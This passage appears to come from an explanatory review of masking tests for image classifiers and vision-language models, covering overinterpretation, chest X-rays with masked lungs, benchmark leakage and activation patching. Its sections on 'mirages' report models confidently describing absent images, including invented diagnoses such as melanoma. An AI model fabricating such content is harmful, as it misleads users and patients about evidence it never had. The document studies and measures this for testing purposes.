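Most comparisons with later networks still use patches chosen by people, so they don't settle the question. *What can human minimal videos tell us about dynamic recognition models?* (2021) applied the idea to short clips of rowing. Human recognition dropped by 0.63 when the researchers reduced the visible area and by 0.68 when they reduced the information over time. A network trained to recognise rowing had significantly smaller drops, although it did well on ordinary clips.

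The 2026 study by Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues is much larger, with 4,360 participants and 36 videos from cameras worn by people in kitchens. Participants described the action in up to three words, and the researchers reduced each clip through up to seven levels of corner crops. Human accuracy fell by 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the action, between the smallest recognisable crop and its reduced versions. The model's confidence changed much less, from a rise of about 2 points for "close" to a fall of 19 points for "turn on".

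Human viewers mostly failed when a crop removed the object that the person in the video was handling. The crops that the model classified correctly removed about as much of that object as the crops it got wrong, and its failures depended more on the loss of the surroundings. In one video of the action "put", the model stayed correct with only 3% of the object and 0.6% of the hand visible, because most of the other kitchen objects remained. Another crop of the same video kept nearly all of the object but removed 96% of these surroundings, and the model changed its answer to "close".

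This result is better evidence about what the model uses than about how abruptly it fails. The crops again came from a search based on human answers, and the researchers stopped testing people on smaller crops once recognition had failed, so they couldn't measure whether it ever returned. The model, Side4Video, is from 2023, and the result may not hold for the latest vision-language models. To compare the limits fairly, researchers would need to run the full search separately for people and for each new model, then test each on the other's smallest crops.

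## Systems that keep answering after the evidence is masked

Some masking runs never reach a failure point. Suppose a tester hides the wheels of a bus, then the lettering, then the whole bus, and the classifier still outputs "bus" with high confidence. This result is informative because something other than the visible bus must be producing the answer. It could be the street behind the bus, the colour or outline of the mask, or a tendency to answer "bus" when the input contains very little.

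When a system keeps answering after the evidence is masked, that counts as a finding only if the tester had a reason to expect failure, since a system with several genuine cues should survive the loss of one. The reason may be that people can't tell what the remaining pixels show. It may also come from medical knowledge, such as expecting a system to fail at detecting pneumonia when the lungs are masked, because the signs are there. The expectation is strongest when the tester removes the image and asks a question about it. The tester should also decide beforehand what failure would look like. With ten equally common classes, accuracy should fall to about 10%. A system that replies in words should say that it has no image when the image has been removed.

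### Overinterpretation

Overinterpretation means giving a confident answer based on parts of an image that mean nothing to people. Carter and colleagues introduce the idea with a classifier that relied partly on rulers in photographs to detect cancer. Dermatologists had placed a ruler beside a patch of skin when they already suspected cancer, so the ruler predicted the diagnosis. Unlike the rulers, which people can recognise, the patterns that Carter and colleagues went on to find were scattered pixels that made little sense to people.

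Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect this fault. An overfitted classifier is less accurate on new pictures because it has learned details that occur only in its training pictures. But an overinterpreting classifier can do well on new pictures from the same source, because they contain the same patterns. Its accuracy may drop only when the pictures come from somewhere else, such as a clinic where nobody uses rulers.

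Overinterpretation also differs from an adversarial example, because the visible pixels keep their original values and the tester only hides the others.

### Confident answers from 51 pixels

Carter and colleagues used backward selection, which repeatedly masks the pixel that matters least, to reduce each CIFAR-10 photograph to its last 5% of pixels, about 51 out of 1,024. They set the rest to zero, which stood for the average colour, and measured the accuracy of three kinds of network on the reduced photographs. They also trained new networks on these photographs alone.

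| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network trained on selected 5% | New network trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks lost almost no accuracy when 95% of each photograph was missing, as long as backward selection had chosen the remaining pixels. When the remaining pixels were chosen at random, the networks did no better than guessing. Their average confidence was 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points higher on the selected pixels than on the full photographs. All three designs date from the mid-2010s, so these figures describe an older generation of classifiers.

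Four people tried the same task on 100 photographs that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. With 5% of the pixels visible, they were right 19.2% of the time on average, compared with about 94% for people viewing whole photographs. Carter and colleagues suggest that the participants beat the 10% expected from guessing by using colour, since a few blue pixels make an aeroplane, a ship or a bird more likely. Neither the small number of participants nor their lack of practice with such pictures easily explains so large a gap between masked and whole photographs.

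Even an adversarially robust network, trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, gave confident answers from pixels that made no sense to people.

#### How much of this comes from the search

The high accuracy is partly a product of the search. Backward selection keeps the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence in its own answer, so the network is unlikely to then change that answer. Although about 51 pixels can be enough, the result doesn't show that the network relies on those same pixels when it receives the whole photograph, where it may also be using the animal's shape.

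The pixels selected using one network were also much less useful to other networks. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On those same subsets, a second ResNet18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, reached 25.8%, a ResNet20 reached 29.2% and a VGG16 reached 27.5%. Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that predict the label, and that each network learns its own selection of them. Alternatively, the search may exploit quirks in how one network responds to nearly blank pictures, as Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks sometimes did.

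To show that the patterns are real properties of the photographs, Carter and colleagues trained the new networks in the table. They argue that if the selected pixels were only quirks of one network, a new network couldn't learn from them and then classify unseen photographs. The new networks did so with 93 to 95% accuracy, even when their design differed from that of the network used to select the pixels.

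That argument has a gap, because the original network chose the pixels in the test photographs as well as the training photographs. Their positions could therefore reveal its answer to the new network. Rong and colleagues' classifier, trained only on the shapes of masks, showed how strong such a leak can be on CIFAR-10. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the predicted class instead of the true one, so the selection still depended on the prediction, though not on the true label. The random subsets were chosen without regard to the photograph, which rules out this leak, and networks trained on them still reached 50 to 54%. About 51 scattered pixels therefore contain information about the class, though perhaps much less than one might infer from the 95%.

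#### Plates, bamboo and sky

Carter and colleagues tested Inception v3, another network from the mid-2010s, on ImageNet, using the faster batched gradient search and a threshold of 0.9. Many of the sufficient pixels lay outside the object. The pixels for a pizza traced the plate and the table behind it, and those for a giant panda included bamboo, which probably appears in many of the panda photographs. The pixels for a traffic light and a street sign were in the sky.

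Across 1,000 photographs, the selected pixels were concentrated along the borders, which Carter and colleagues interpret as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. The same search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where exact backward selection did not, so the individual examples support this interpretation better than the overall map does. New Inception v3 networks trained on a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, against about 77% for the original network on full photographs, but here too the choice of pixels may itself have carried information about the class.

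Testers can easily miss that a system keeps answering after the evidence is masked if they use smooth masks or rectangles, which favour compact regions. Carter and colleagues warn that explanation methods designed to match human expectations can make a faulty classifier look sound.

#### Small subsets as a warning

The size of a sufficient subset can also help indicate whether a single answer is wrong. For all three CIFAR-10 networks, the subsets were smaller when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This is surprising, because the networks were less confident in their wrong answers and should have needed more pixels to reach the threshold. Someone debugging a network could use this finding by checking the photographs with the smallest subsets first. Carter and colleagues don't use subset size to compare different networks, because confidence may not mean the same thing from one network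 to another.

Ensembling, one of two methods tested for reducing overinterpretation, has several networks classify the same image and averages their class scores. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1% on the test photographs, and from 75.1% to 77.0% on CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted copies of them. The ensemble also had larger sufficient subsets than its member networks.

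Carter and colleagues count larger subsets as an improvement because people recognised more photographs when more pixels were visible. But an ensemble may need more pixels only because each of its networks needs a different meaningless pattern, and combining five such patterns would enlarge the subset without making it more meaningful.

The other method was input dropout, which sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero during both training and use. ResNet18 lost about one point of accuracy on ordinary photographs but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on corrupted ones, and its subsets grew. This is better evidence of a repair, because the gain on corrupted photographs doesn't depend on how a larger subset is interpreted. Neither method removes the patterns from the training data, so a new network can still learn them.

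### Chest X-rays without lungs

People can only judge whether the remaining pixels look meaningful to them. In medicine, a tester can start from knowledge of where a disease appears. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) masked the lungs in chest X-rays and checked whether a classifier could still detect disease.

They used 93,203 images from PadChest, a public collection, and five labels: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), air around the lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (effusion). They made five versions of the images:

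- the full X-ray
- the X-ray with the lungs masked along their outline
- the X-ray with a rectangle around the lungs masked
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs

They trained a separate set of DenseNet-121 networks on each version and tested each set on all five. The rectangle hides the shape of the lungs, which a mask that follows their outline would leave visible. It also covers the heart, whose size the classifier needs for one of the labels.

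The measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Networks trained and tested on the same version had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93 for effusion. With the whole rectangle masked, the lowest AUC for any label was 0.74, for pneumonia.

Part of this information may come from who the patient is. Sourget and colleagues trained a simple model on only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. It scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia without any image. A network could estimate some of these facts from the shoulders and the edges of the picture. But the networks given images with the lungs masked did better than the simple model on every label, so they must have used other information too.

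These networks had never received an X-ray with lungs, so their success shows only that the rest of the picture predicts disease. To test whether an ordinary classifier uses the rest of the picture, Sourget and colleagues gave the masked images to networks trained on full X-rays. For every label, these networks did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. When everything outside the outline of the lungs was masked, they were close to guessing or worse for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia.

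Masks that left some evidence visible could explain part of this. Fluid around a lung can lie just outside a tight mask, and because a program drew the lung outlines, some masks may have left a strip of lung uncovered. To address this, Sourget and colleagues widened the mask in steps. For most labels, the largest drop in score came only when the mask covered most of the picture, and the score for pneumonia stayed above 0.5 until nothing was visible. A thin uncovered strip can't explain either result. When they instead masked everything except the lungs, they had to leave a wide margin around the lungs visible before the results came close to those on full X-rays. The classifiers seem to use something near the lungs and, for some images, something at the border.

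The fill could still have contributed, since the networks trained on full X-rays had no training images with large masked areas. It may have lowered the scores on the isolated lungs in particular. It is harder to see how it could have raised the scores on X-rays without lungs.

The same procedure gave a very different result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. On 1,345 photographs of the retina from a collection called Chákṣu, networks trained and tested on the same version had these scores:

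| Visible part | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

Masking the disc reduced the network's performance to near chance, as it should, and masking everything else improved it. This makes the X-ray result more convincing, because it shows that the procedure doesn't find a shortcut in every dataset.

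Other collections have shown the same problem as PadChest. Sourget and colleagues cite work by Haynes and colleagues, whose Covid-19 classifiers could still separate healthy from unhealthy patients using images that excluded the lungs. They also cite good results by Hemelings and colleagues on retinal photographs without the optic disc, and a melanoma study by Bissoto and colleagues that removed the lesion from the images. In the last two studies, the researchers trained and tested on the same kind of masked image, so the results are better evidence about the collections than about any classifier trained on full images.

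### Questions about an image that isn't there

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in text. A tester can leave out the image and keep the question, which avoids having to choose a fill. The model then has no visual evidence for answering a question like "What is the diagnosis?"

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines a short account of a patient with one or more images and a list of possible answers. They tested six models: GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-VL2. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. These have five options, so guessing gives 20%. DeepSeek-VL2 was much weaker than the others,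 at 33% on NEJM even with images. The other five scored as follows, with the image and without it:

| Model | NEJM | JAMA | 175 questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% / 67.6% | 86.6% / 82.9% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 65.0% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% / 67.0% | 84.8% / 82.7% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% / 66.5% | 80.5% / 78.4% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
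| GPT-4o | 66.9% / 37.3% | 69.9% / 68.9% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

On JAMA, most models lost only a few points, which may mean that the patient's history is enough to answer many of the questions. The 175 selected questions are a better test, and four models still answered more than a third of them correctly without the image. GPT-4o scored only 3.4%, far below chance, because it often refused to answer. Refusing was the right response, so a tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers to avoid giving the most careful model the worst score.

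The figures come from the October 2025 version of the study. Topol (2026) announced in June 2026 that *Nature Medicine* had published his team's stress tests of medical reasoning in such models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5. The published paper appears to be a revised version of that study.

#### Mirages

Multiple-choice questions push a model to pick an answer. In *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) also used open questions. They wrote 200 about images in 20 fields, from medicine to street scenes, and supplied no images. They counted a "mirage" whenever a model described the missing image without expressing any doubt. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Every model they tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With added instructions of a kind common in model evaluations, most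 models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

The descriptions were detailed, down to the numbers on car licence plates. Asadi and colleagues distinguish these mirages from hallucinations, in which a model adds false details to material it has. In a mirage, the model invents the whole image, and readers can't tell this from the wording.

For five kinds of medical image, researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro the same question 200 times without providing an image. "Normal" and refusals to give a diagnosis were among the most common responses. But diseases were more common in total, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph fails to upload could therefore get a frightening diagnosis instead of an error message.

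Asadi and colleagues also measured accuracy without images on six established benchmarks, three medical and three general, for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. They report a "mirage score":

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

The models averaged 70 to 80%, and the benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%. These scores look worse than they are, because the formula counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 70% of the time with images and tosses a coin without them has a mirage score of 71%. Subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies corrects for this. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 was right 61.5% of the time with images and 43.8% without. Its mirage score is 71%. With five options per question, the corrected value is

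(43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) = 57%

More than half of its improvement over guessing was therefore possible without the images, which is still a lot for a benchmark meant to test vision.

### Leaked answers or ignored images

A high score without the image has two possible explanations. The model may ignore images and answer from the text even when it has both. Or the questions may leak their answers, and then a model that normally examines the image could also do well without it. If the text and the image are each enough for the answer, as with the wheels and the lettering on the invented bus, removing the image leaves the answer unchanged even if the model was using it.

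*Mirage* reports evidence that questions can leak their answers. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen 2.5, a small language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images, and trained it on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection about chest X-rays. On test questions it hadn't been trained on, it did better than all the vision-language models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that referred to features of X-rays it had never received. Since the model had no images, the questions must contain enough clues to produce the answers, perhaps because the people who wrote them followed the same habits in both the training and test sets.

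Gu and colleagues found more direct signs of where such clues are. On the 175 questions that need the image, they replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. If the text had described the disease, this should have made the right answer easier to spot. Instead, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the same as guessing. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. GPT-5 had apparently been using the original wrong options as a clue, either because the published questions were in its training data or because the set of options suggests which one is correct. Changing only the order of the options lowered accuracy without the image by less, from 37.7% to 32.0%, or ten questions.

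Benchmark developers may try to remove leaks by telling a model that the image is missing, asking it to guess, and discarding the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues found that this misses many leaks. GPT-5.1 was usually less accurate when they told it to guess than when they asked the question as though the image were there. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, it did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five. They propose that the model works in two different ways, one of which draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. The warning may instead just make the model more cautious, and they say they haven't identified the mechanism. In either case, a tester should remove the image without changing the question.

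#### Removing the questions that leak

B-Clean, a procedure that Asadi and colleagues propose, removes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. They applied it to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro:

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before / after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before / after | Gemini 3 Pro, before / after |
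|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% / 67.1% | 68.0% / 68.2% | 81.0% / 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% / 41.1% | 65.9% / 39.1% | 77.8% / 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% / 15.4% | 63.5% / 22.1% | 68.8% / 23.2% |

The procedure removed about three quarters of the questions, but this doesn't mean three quarters leaked. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions by luck.

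The remaining MMMU-Pro questions are good evidence that the models use images. All three models failed every one of these questions without the image but answered 67 to 73% correctly with it, far above the 25% expected from guessing. On MicroVQA, the same models scored close to or below chance. Either the microscope images were too hard for them, or the text of the remaining questions pointed towards a wrong answer. Misleading text probably played some part, because B-Clean keeps exactly the questions that the models get wrong from the text. The same model can therefore depend on the image for one kind of question and gain almost nothing from it for another.

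Asadi and colleagues argue that accuracy on these benchmarks can't show whether models used the images, though they don't claim that models never do. Many studies don't check whether the images were used. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which compares five models on 298 radiology questions, lists the lack of a test with missing inputs among its limitations, so its results can't show how much the images contributed.

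### The correct image, no image and a wrong image

*Mirage Probes* (2026) describes the comparison with and without the image in symbols. For a model *M*, an image *x* and a question *q*, the tester records

*r*_img = *M*(*x*, *q*) and *r*_∅ = *M*(∅, *q*)

where ∅ means that there is no image. The reply *r*_img can't by itself reveal whether the model used the picture, so *Mirage Probes* compares it with *r*_∅ and treats the comparison only as an indirect sign. Two identical replies are what a tester would expect from a model that ignores the picture, but also from one that reads it and finds what the text already suggested.

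A wrong image can separate these cases because it makes the picture and the text disagree. The tester keeps the question and the options, but swaps in an image that supports one of the other options. Three invented models illustrate the possible results on questions with five options:

| Test | Needs the image | Ignores the image | Uses the image but can also answer from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
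| Correct image: gives the original answer | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| No image: gives the original answer | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| Wrong image: gives the original answer | 5% | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong image: gives the answer that the new image supports | 80% | 5% | 75% |

Given the correct image, a model that needs it, a model that uses it but can manage without it, and a model that ignores it all look the same. Removing the image identifies the model that needs it, but the other two still look almost alike until they are given the wrong image.

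Gu and colleagues ran this test on 40 NEJM questions for which the answer depends closely on a visual feature. After the swap, the correct answer was the one that the new image supported:

| Model | Original image | Swapped image | Highest possible score after the swap if the model ignored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% | 19.2% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% | 23.3% |
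| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | 63.3% |

The last column follows from arithmetic. A model that ignored the image would give the same answers after the swap as before. GPT-5 gave the original answer 83.3% of the time before the swap, so if it had ignored the image, at most 16.7% of its answers could have matched the new one. It reached 51.7%, so it must have changed many of its answers because of the image. The same reasoning applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. For o4-mini the margin is only nine points, which is small on 40 questions, and for GPT-4o the test is inconclusive.

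Gu and colleagues emphasise the drop of more than 30 points for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they attribute to brittle associations between images and answers. The models may sometimes have relied more on the text, or on a memory of the original question, than on the picture. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the drop could also have occurred because some of the new images were harder to interpret. Total accuracy can't settle this, because a model that sticks to the original answer scores the same as one that misreads the new image and chooses a third option. A tester should count these two errors separately, and should also show each new image with its own original question to check whether the model can read it.

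It also helps to run every question several times with the same image. Models often vary their replies at random, so some answers would change even without a swap. Only changes beyond the number seen in these repeats are evidence that the image made a difference.

#### When the right response is to decline

If a model is given the wrong image and it supports none of the answer options, the model should say that the image doesn't fit the question. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 vision-language models on 19,004 samples in which the image was related to the question, unrelated to it, or just blank or noise. The models' mirage rates ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%. They propose a separate filter that compares the question with each patch of the image inside another network, CLIP, and withholds the answer when they don't match. The filter alone reduced the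 mirage rate to 7.5%, but it sorted the images into the three groups with 83.5% accuracy, and it doesn't change the model itself.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) instead trains the model to answer only when given the valid image for a question. The training set pairs each question with the valid image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's scan), and a wrong image of a different kind. Training adjusts small sets of weights added to the language part of the model and leaves the vision part unchanged. In 15 runs with ten different models, the mirage rate on invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

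After training, the models no longer produced mirages on blank images, but they still produced some when given the wrong image of the right kind. An auditor who tested such a model only with blank images would find no fault, even though the model could still answer a question about one patient's scan by describing another's. The trained models also declined some questions that came with valid images, so the auditor needs to test the correct image again after training.

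A system can also run this comparison during use by asking the model each question with and without the image. Asadi and colleagues report that such checks, along with comparisons between different types of data, reduced the mirage rate of a system for heart images to zero without lowering its diagnostic accuracy. The system can't reject every answer that stays the same without the image, because the text and the image may both point to the right diagnosis.

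## Finding the failing part inside a classifier

Suppose a classifier should recognise a bus from either its wheels or its lettering. In a masking run, it stops predicting "bus" once the wheels are hidden, although the lettering is still visible. An early layer may respond so strongly to the edges of the mask that the signal from the letters is lost. A middle layer may detect the letters but fail to combine them into a feature for lettering on a vehicle. Or that feature may be active, but the last layer gives it too little weight. All three faults can produce the same failure point, but each needs a different repair.

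It's also possible that the mask hid too much of the bus and nothing inside the network failed. The tester should first check that the visible part is enough to identify the bus, for example by asking people what it shows.

### Comparing clean and masked activations

An activation is the number that a unit inside the network outputs for a particular image. The tester runs the clean image and the masked image, saves the activations of every layer, and calculates how far apart they are:

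*D_l* = ‖*a_l*(clean) − *a_l*(masked)‖ / ‖*a_l*(clean)‖

Here *a_l* is the list of all activations in layer *l*, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a list's entries. Dividing by the size of the clean activations makes layers whose activations differ in scale comparable.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, use a similar measure, divided by the size of the change in the image. They ran ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on clean and corrupted photographs and counted a feature as robust if its change stayed below a threshold. The share of robust features shrank from the early layers to the deep ones for all 15 kinds of corruption.

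This doesn't prove that the deepest layer is at fault, because even a layer that works perfectly will produce different output when its input is damaged. A wheel detector, for example, should stop responding when the wheels are hidden. Yang and colleagues also tried a repair at five depths, using a training procedure that keeps a layer's most stable filters and replaces the others with altered copies of them. At the shallowest depth, the repair raised accuracy on corrupted photographs from 32.9% to 34.8%. At the deepest, where the fewest features were robust, it lowered accuracy to 30.6%. The deepest repair also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 69.2% to 66.5%, so the repair itself may have done some damage.

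The size of a difference also doesn't show its effect on the answer. Suppose a layer has two units with clean activations of 3 and 5, and the next layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0. A mask that changes the activations to 3 and 1 leaves the score at 3. Another mask changes them to 2 and 5. This difference is only a quarter as large, but it lowers the score to 2.

Summary measures of similarity have the same weakness. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) compares the internal features of clean images with those of their blurred copies. A transformer tuned on blurred images was more robust than the original model, but its similarities were nearly identical, so the measure did not show what had improved. Another common measure, CKA, compares two layers by which images each represents as similar. *Feature Evolution and Migration during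 Vision Transformer Training* (2026) warns that two layers can have a high CKA while encoding different features, or a low CKA while encoding related ones.

The comparison is most reliable for ruling components out. If a component has exactly the same output in both runs, it can't have passed the mask's effect on to later layers. A sudden rise in *D_l* between two layers is a reason to test the components between them first, by changing them and measuring the effect on the answer.

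### Masking units inside the network

One such change is to set a unit's activation to zero and run the rest of the network. DD-CAM, a tool by Khadka and colleagues, does this near the end of the network and uses delta debugging to choose the units. In a convolutional network, it zeroes whole feature maps in the last convolutional layer. In a vision transformer, it zeroes patch tokens that enter the last block. It always keeps the CLS token, an extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch and from which the network calculates its answer. Since the earlier layers don't change, DD-CAM saves their output and reruns only the remaining layers.

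The search ends with a 1-minimal set of units that preserves the top class. DD-CAM then zeroes each unit in this set separately and weights the unit's map by the resulting drop in the class score. It adds up the weighted maps and enlarges the sum to the size of the image to produce a heat map.

Khadka and colleagues tested DD-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks, which they divided into three groups. They compared its heat maps with those of seven other methods on six measures, and DD-CAM had the best average in 15 of the 18 comparisons. One measure is the average drop, the loss of confidence when the network receives only what the heat map highlights:

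| Networks | DD-CAM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3 | 13.9% | 15.1% |
| VGG-11, VGG-16, VGG-19 | 16.1% | 16.8% |
| ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 | 8.3% | 13.8% |

The advantage is clear for the transformers and small for the convolutional networks. DD-CAM took between 1.5 and 2 seconds per image on average, while Grad-CAM took less than 0.05.

They also compared the heat maps for a DenseNet-121 trained on chest X-rays with boxes that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease in 1,000 chest X-rays. The overlap, measured as shared area divided by combined area, was 0.263 for DD-CAM and 0.181 for the next best method. DD-CAM's maps covered 69% of the box on average, but only 31% of the highlighted area lay inside it. These results don't show how faithful the maps are to the network, because a faithful map should miss the radiologist's box if the classifier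 relies on something outside the lungs.

DD-CAM needs access to the network's activations, which an outside auditor may not have. The enlarged maps are also imprecise, because the last layer divides the image into only a few large cells. In transformers, the CLS token has already collected information from patches all over the image by the last block, so a few remaining patch tokens may be enough only because the CLS token holds the rest of the evidence.

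The search covers only the last layer, so it can't locate a fault in an early one, but it can help explain a wrong answer. Suppose the classifier labels the masked bus "crate". The tester can search for the feature maps that preserve this label and then zero them in the masked run. If the label changes back to "bus", those maps were probably adding false evidence, perhaps from the outline of the mask. If it doesn't, evidence for "bus" may be missing, and the tester can try restoring it.

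### The restoration test

In a restoration test, also known as activation patching, the tester puts a component's undamaged output back into a degraded run to see whether the answer recovers:

1. Run the clean image. Save the output of each component to be tested, and record the confidence in the correct class, *p*_clean.
2. Run the masked image and record the confidence in the same class, *p*_masked.
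3. Run the masked image again. When the network reaches the chosen component, replace its output with the saved clean output, and let all later layers recalculate.
4. Record the new confidence, *p*_restored.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component, removing the previous replacement each time.

The recovery is the share of the lost confidence that returns:

*R* = (*p*_restored − *p*_masked) / (*p*_clean − *p*_masked)

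Suppose the confidence in "bus" is 0.92 on the clean image and 0.18 on the masked one, and restoring a feature map that responds to wheels brings it to 0.70. Then *R* = (0.70 − 0.18) / (0.92 − 0.18) = 0.52 / 0.74, or about 0.70. The same invented network might give these results for one layer:

| Restored component | Confidence in "bus" | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Wheel map | 0.70 | 0.70 |
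| Lettering map | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Wheel map and lettering map | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Randomly chosen map | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Restoring the whole layer checks that the program works, because *R* must be exactly 1 if all information from the image has to pass through that layer. The random map provides a baseline. The values for single maps don't add up to the value for the pair, because the lettering map contributes much more when the wheel map is also restored.

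A value of 0 means the restoration had no effect, and a negative value means it made the answer worse. *R* is unreliable when the mask barely changes the confidence. If the confidence fell only from 0.92 to 0.90, a rise of 0.01 would give an *R* of 0.5.

The result also depends on the scale used to measure the classifier's output. Confidence changes little near 0 and 1 even when the class scores it is computed from change a lot, so many researchers use the difference between the scores instead. For a classifier with two classes, this difference is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and the wheel map's recovery would be about 0.60 instead of 0.70. The tester should choose the scale before running the test.

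The saved output should come from the same photograph. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) instead patches between different images, and describes an "answer-transplant" error, in which the inserted activation imposes the label of the image it came from. The paper excludes this error by using only pairs of images with different correct answers. In the bus example, a tester could insert the wheel map's output from a clean photograph of a truck. If the answer changes to "truck", the map probably carries information about the class as well as wheels.

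### Restoring parts of three vision-language models

*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses restoration to study errors caused by image corruption. It tests three small vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes. In each model, a vision encoder turns the image into tokens, and a language model reads those tokens with the question. With each of 15 corruptions at its strongest level, average accuracy fell from 62.5% to 54.4% for InternVL3-2B, from 65.6% to 53.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 69.4% to 59.0% for Ovis2-4B.

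To find where the damage could be repaired, they restored one part of the vision encoder at a time, replacing its output for all tokens with its output from the clean image. Each block has an attention part, which mixes information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. They measured recovery with the formula for *R*, using the score of the correct option minus the average score of the wrong ones, and averaged the results over 100 images for each corruption.

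Restoring a whole block brought back the clean result exactly, as it should. No single attention part or MLP recovered more than about half of the loss, except the MLP in the last block of Ovis2-4B, which recovered almost all of it. That MLP supplies most of its block's output, so replacing it is nearly the same as replacing the whole block, and the result doesn't single out the MLP.

The best place to restore differed between the models. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, restoring the first MLP reversed most of the damage from blur and digital corruptions, while restoring attention parts in the middle and at the end helped with nearly all corruptions. In InternVL3-2B, restoring each of many middle parts reversed a little of the damage, but restoring some early parts by themselves made the answers worse under corruptions such as blur.

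Piórczyński and colleagues then restored random portions of the last encoder block under heavy noise. To recover half of the lost accuracy, they had to restore about a third of the image patches, or about 60% of the dimensions (the separate numbers that make up each token). In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, restoring less than 20% of the dimensions had almost no effect. A tester who restored one dimension at a time would have missed the damage, even though restoring all of them repaired it.

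These corruptions affect the whole image, while a mask over one object may cause more concentrated damage. The models are small, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the experiment used one set of questions.

### When other units compensate

A unit can matter even if zeroing it changes nothing, because other units may provide the same information. Suppose a layer has one feature for wheels and one for lettering, and a mask silences both. The results then depend on how the later layers combine them:

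| Test | Either feature is enough | Both features are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero one feature in the clean run | "bus" stays | "bus" fails |
| Restore one feature in the masked run | "bus" returns | "bus" doesn't return |

As with cues in the image, testing one feature at a time can miss both, so the tester should run both tests and include pairs or larger groups of components.

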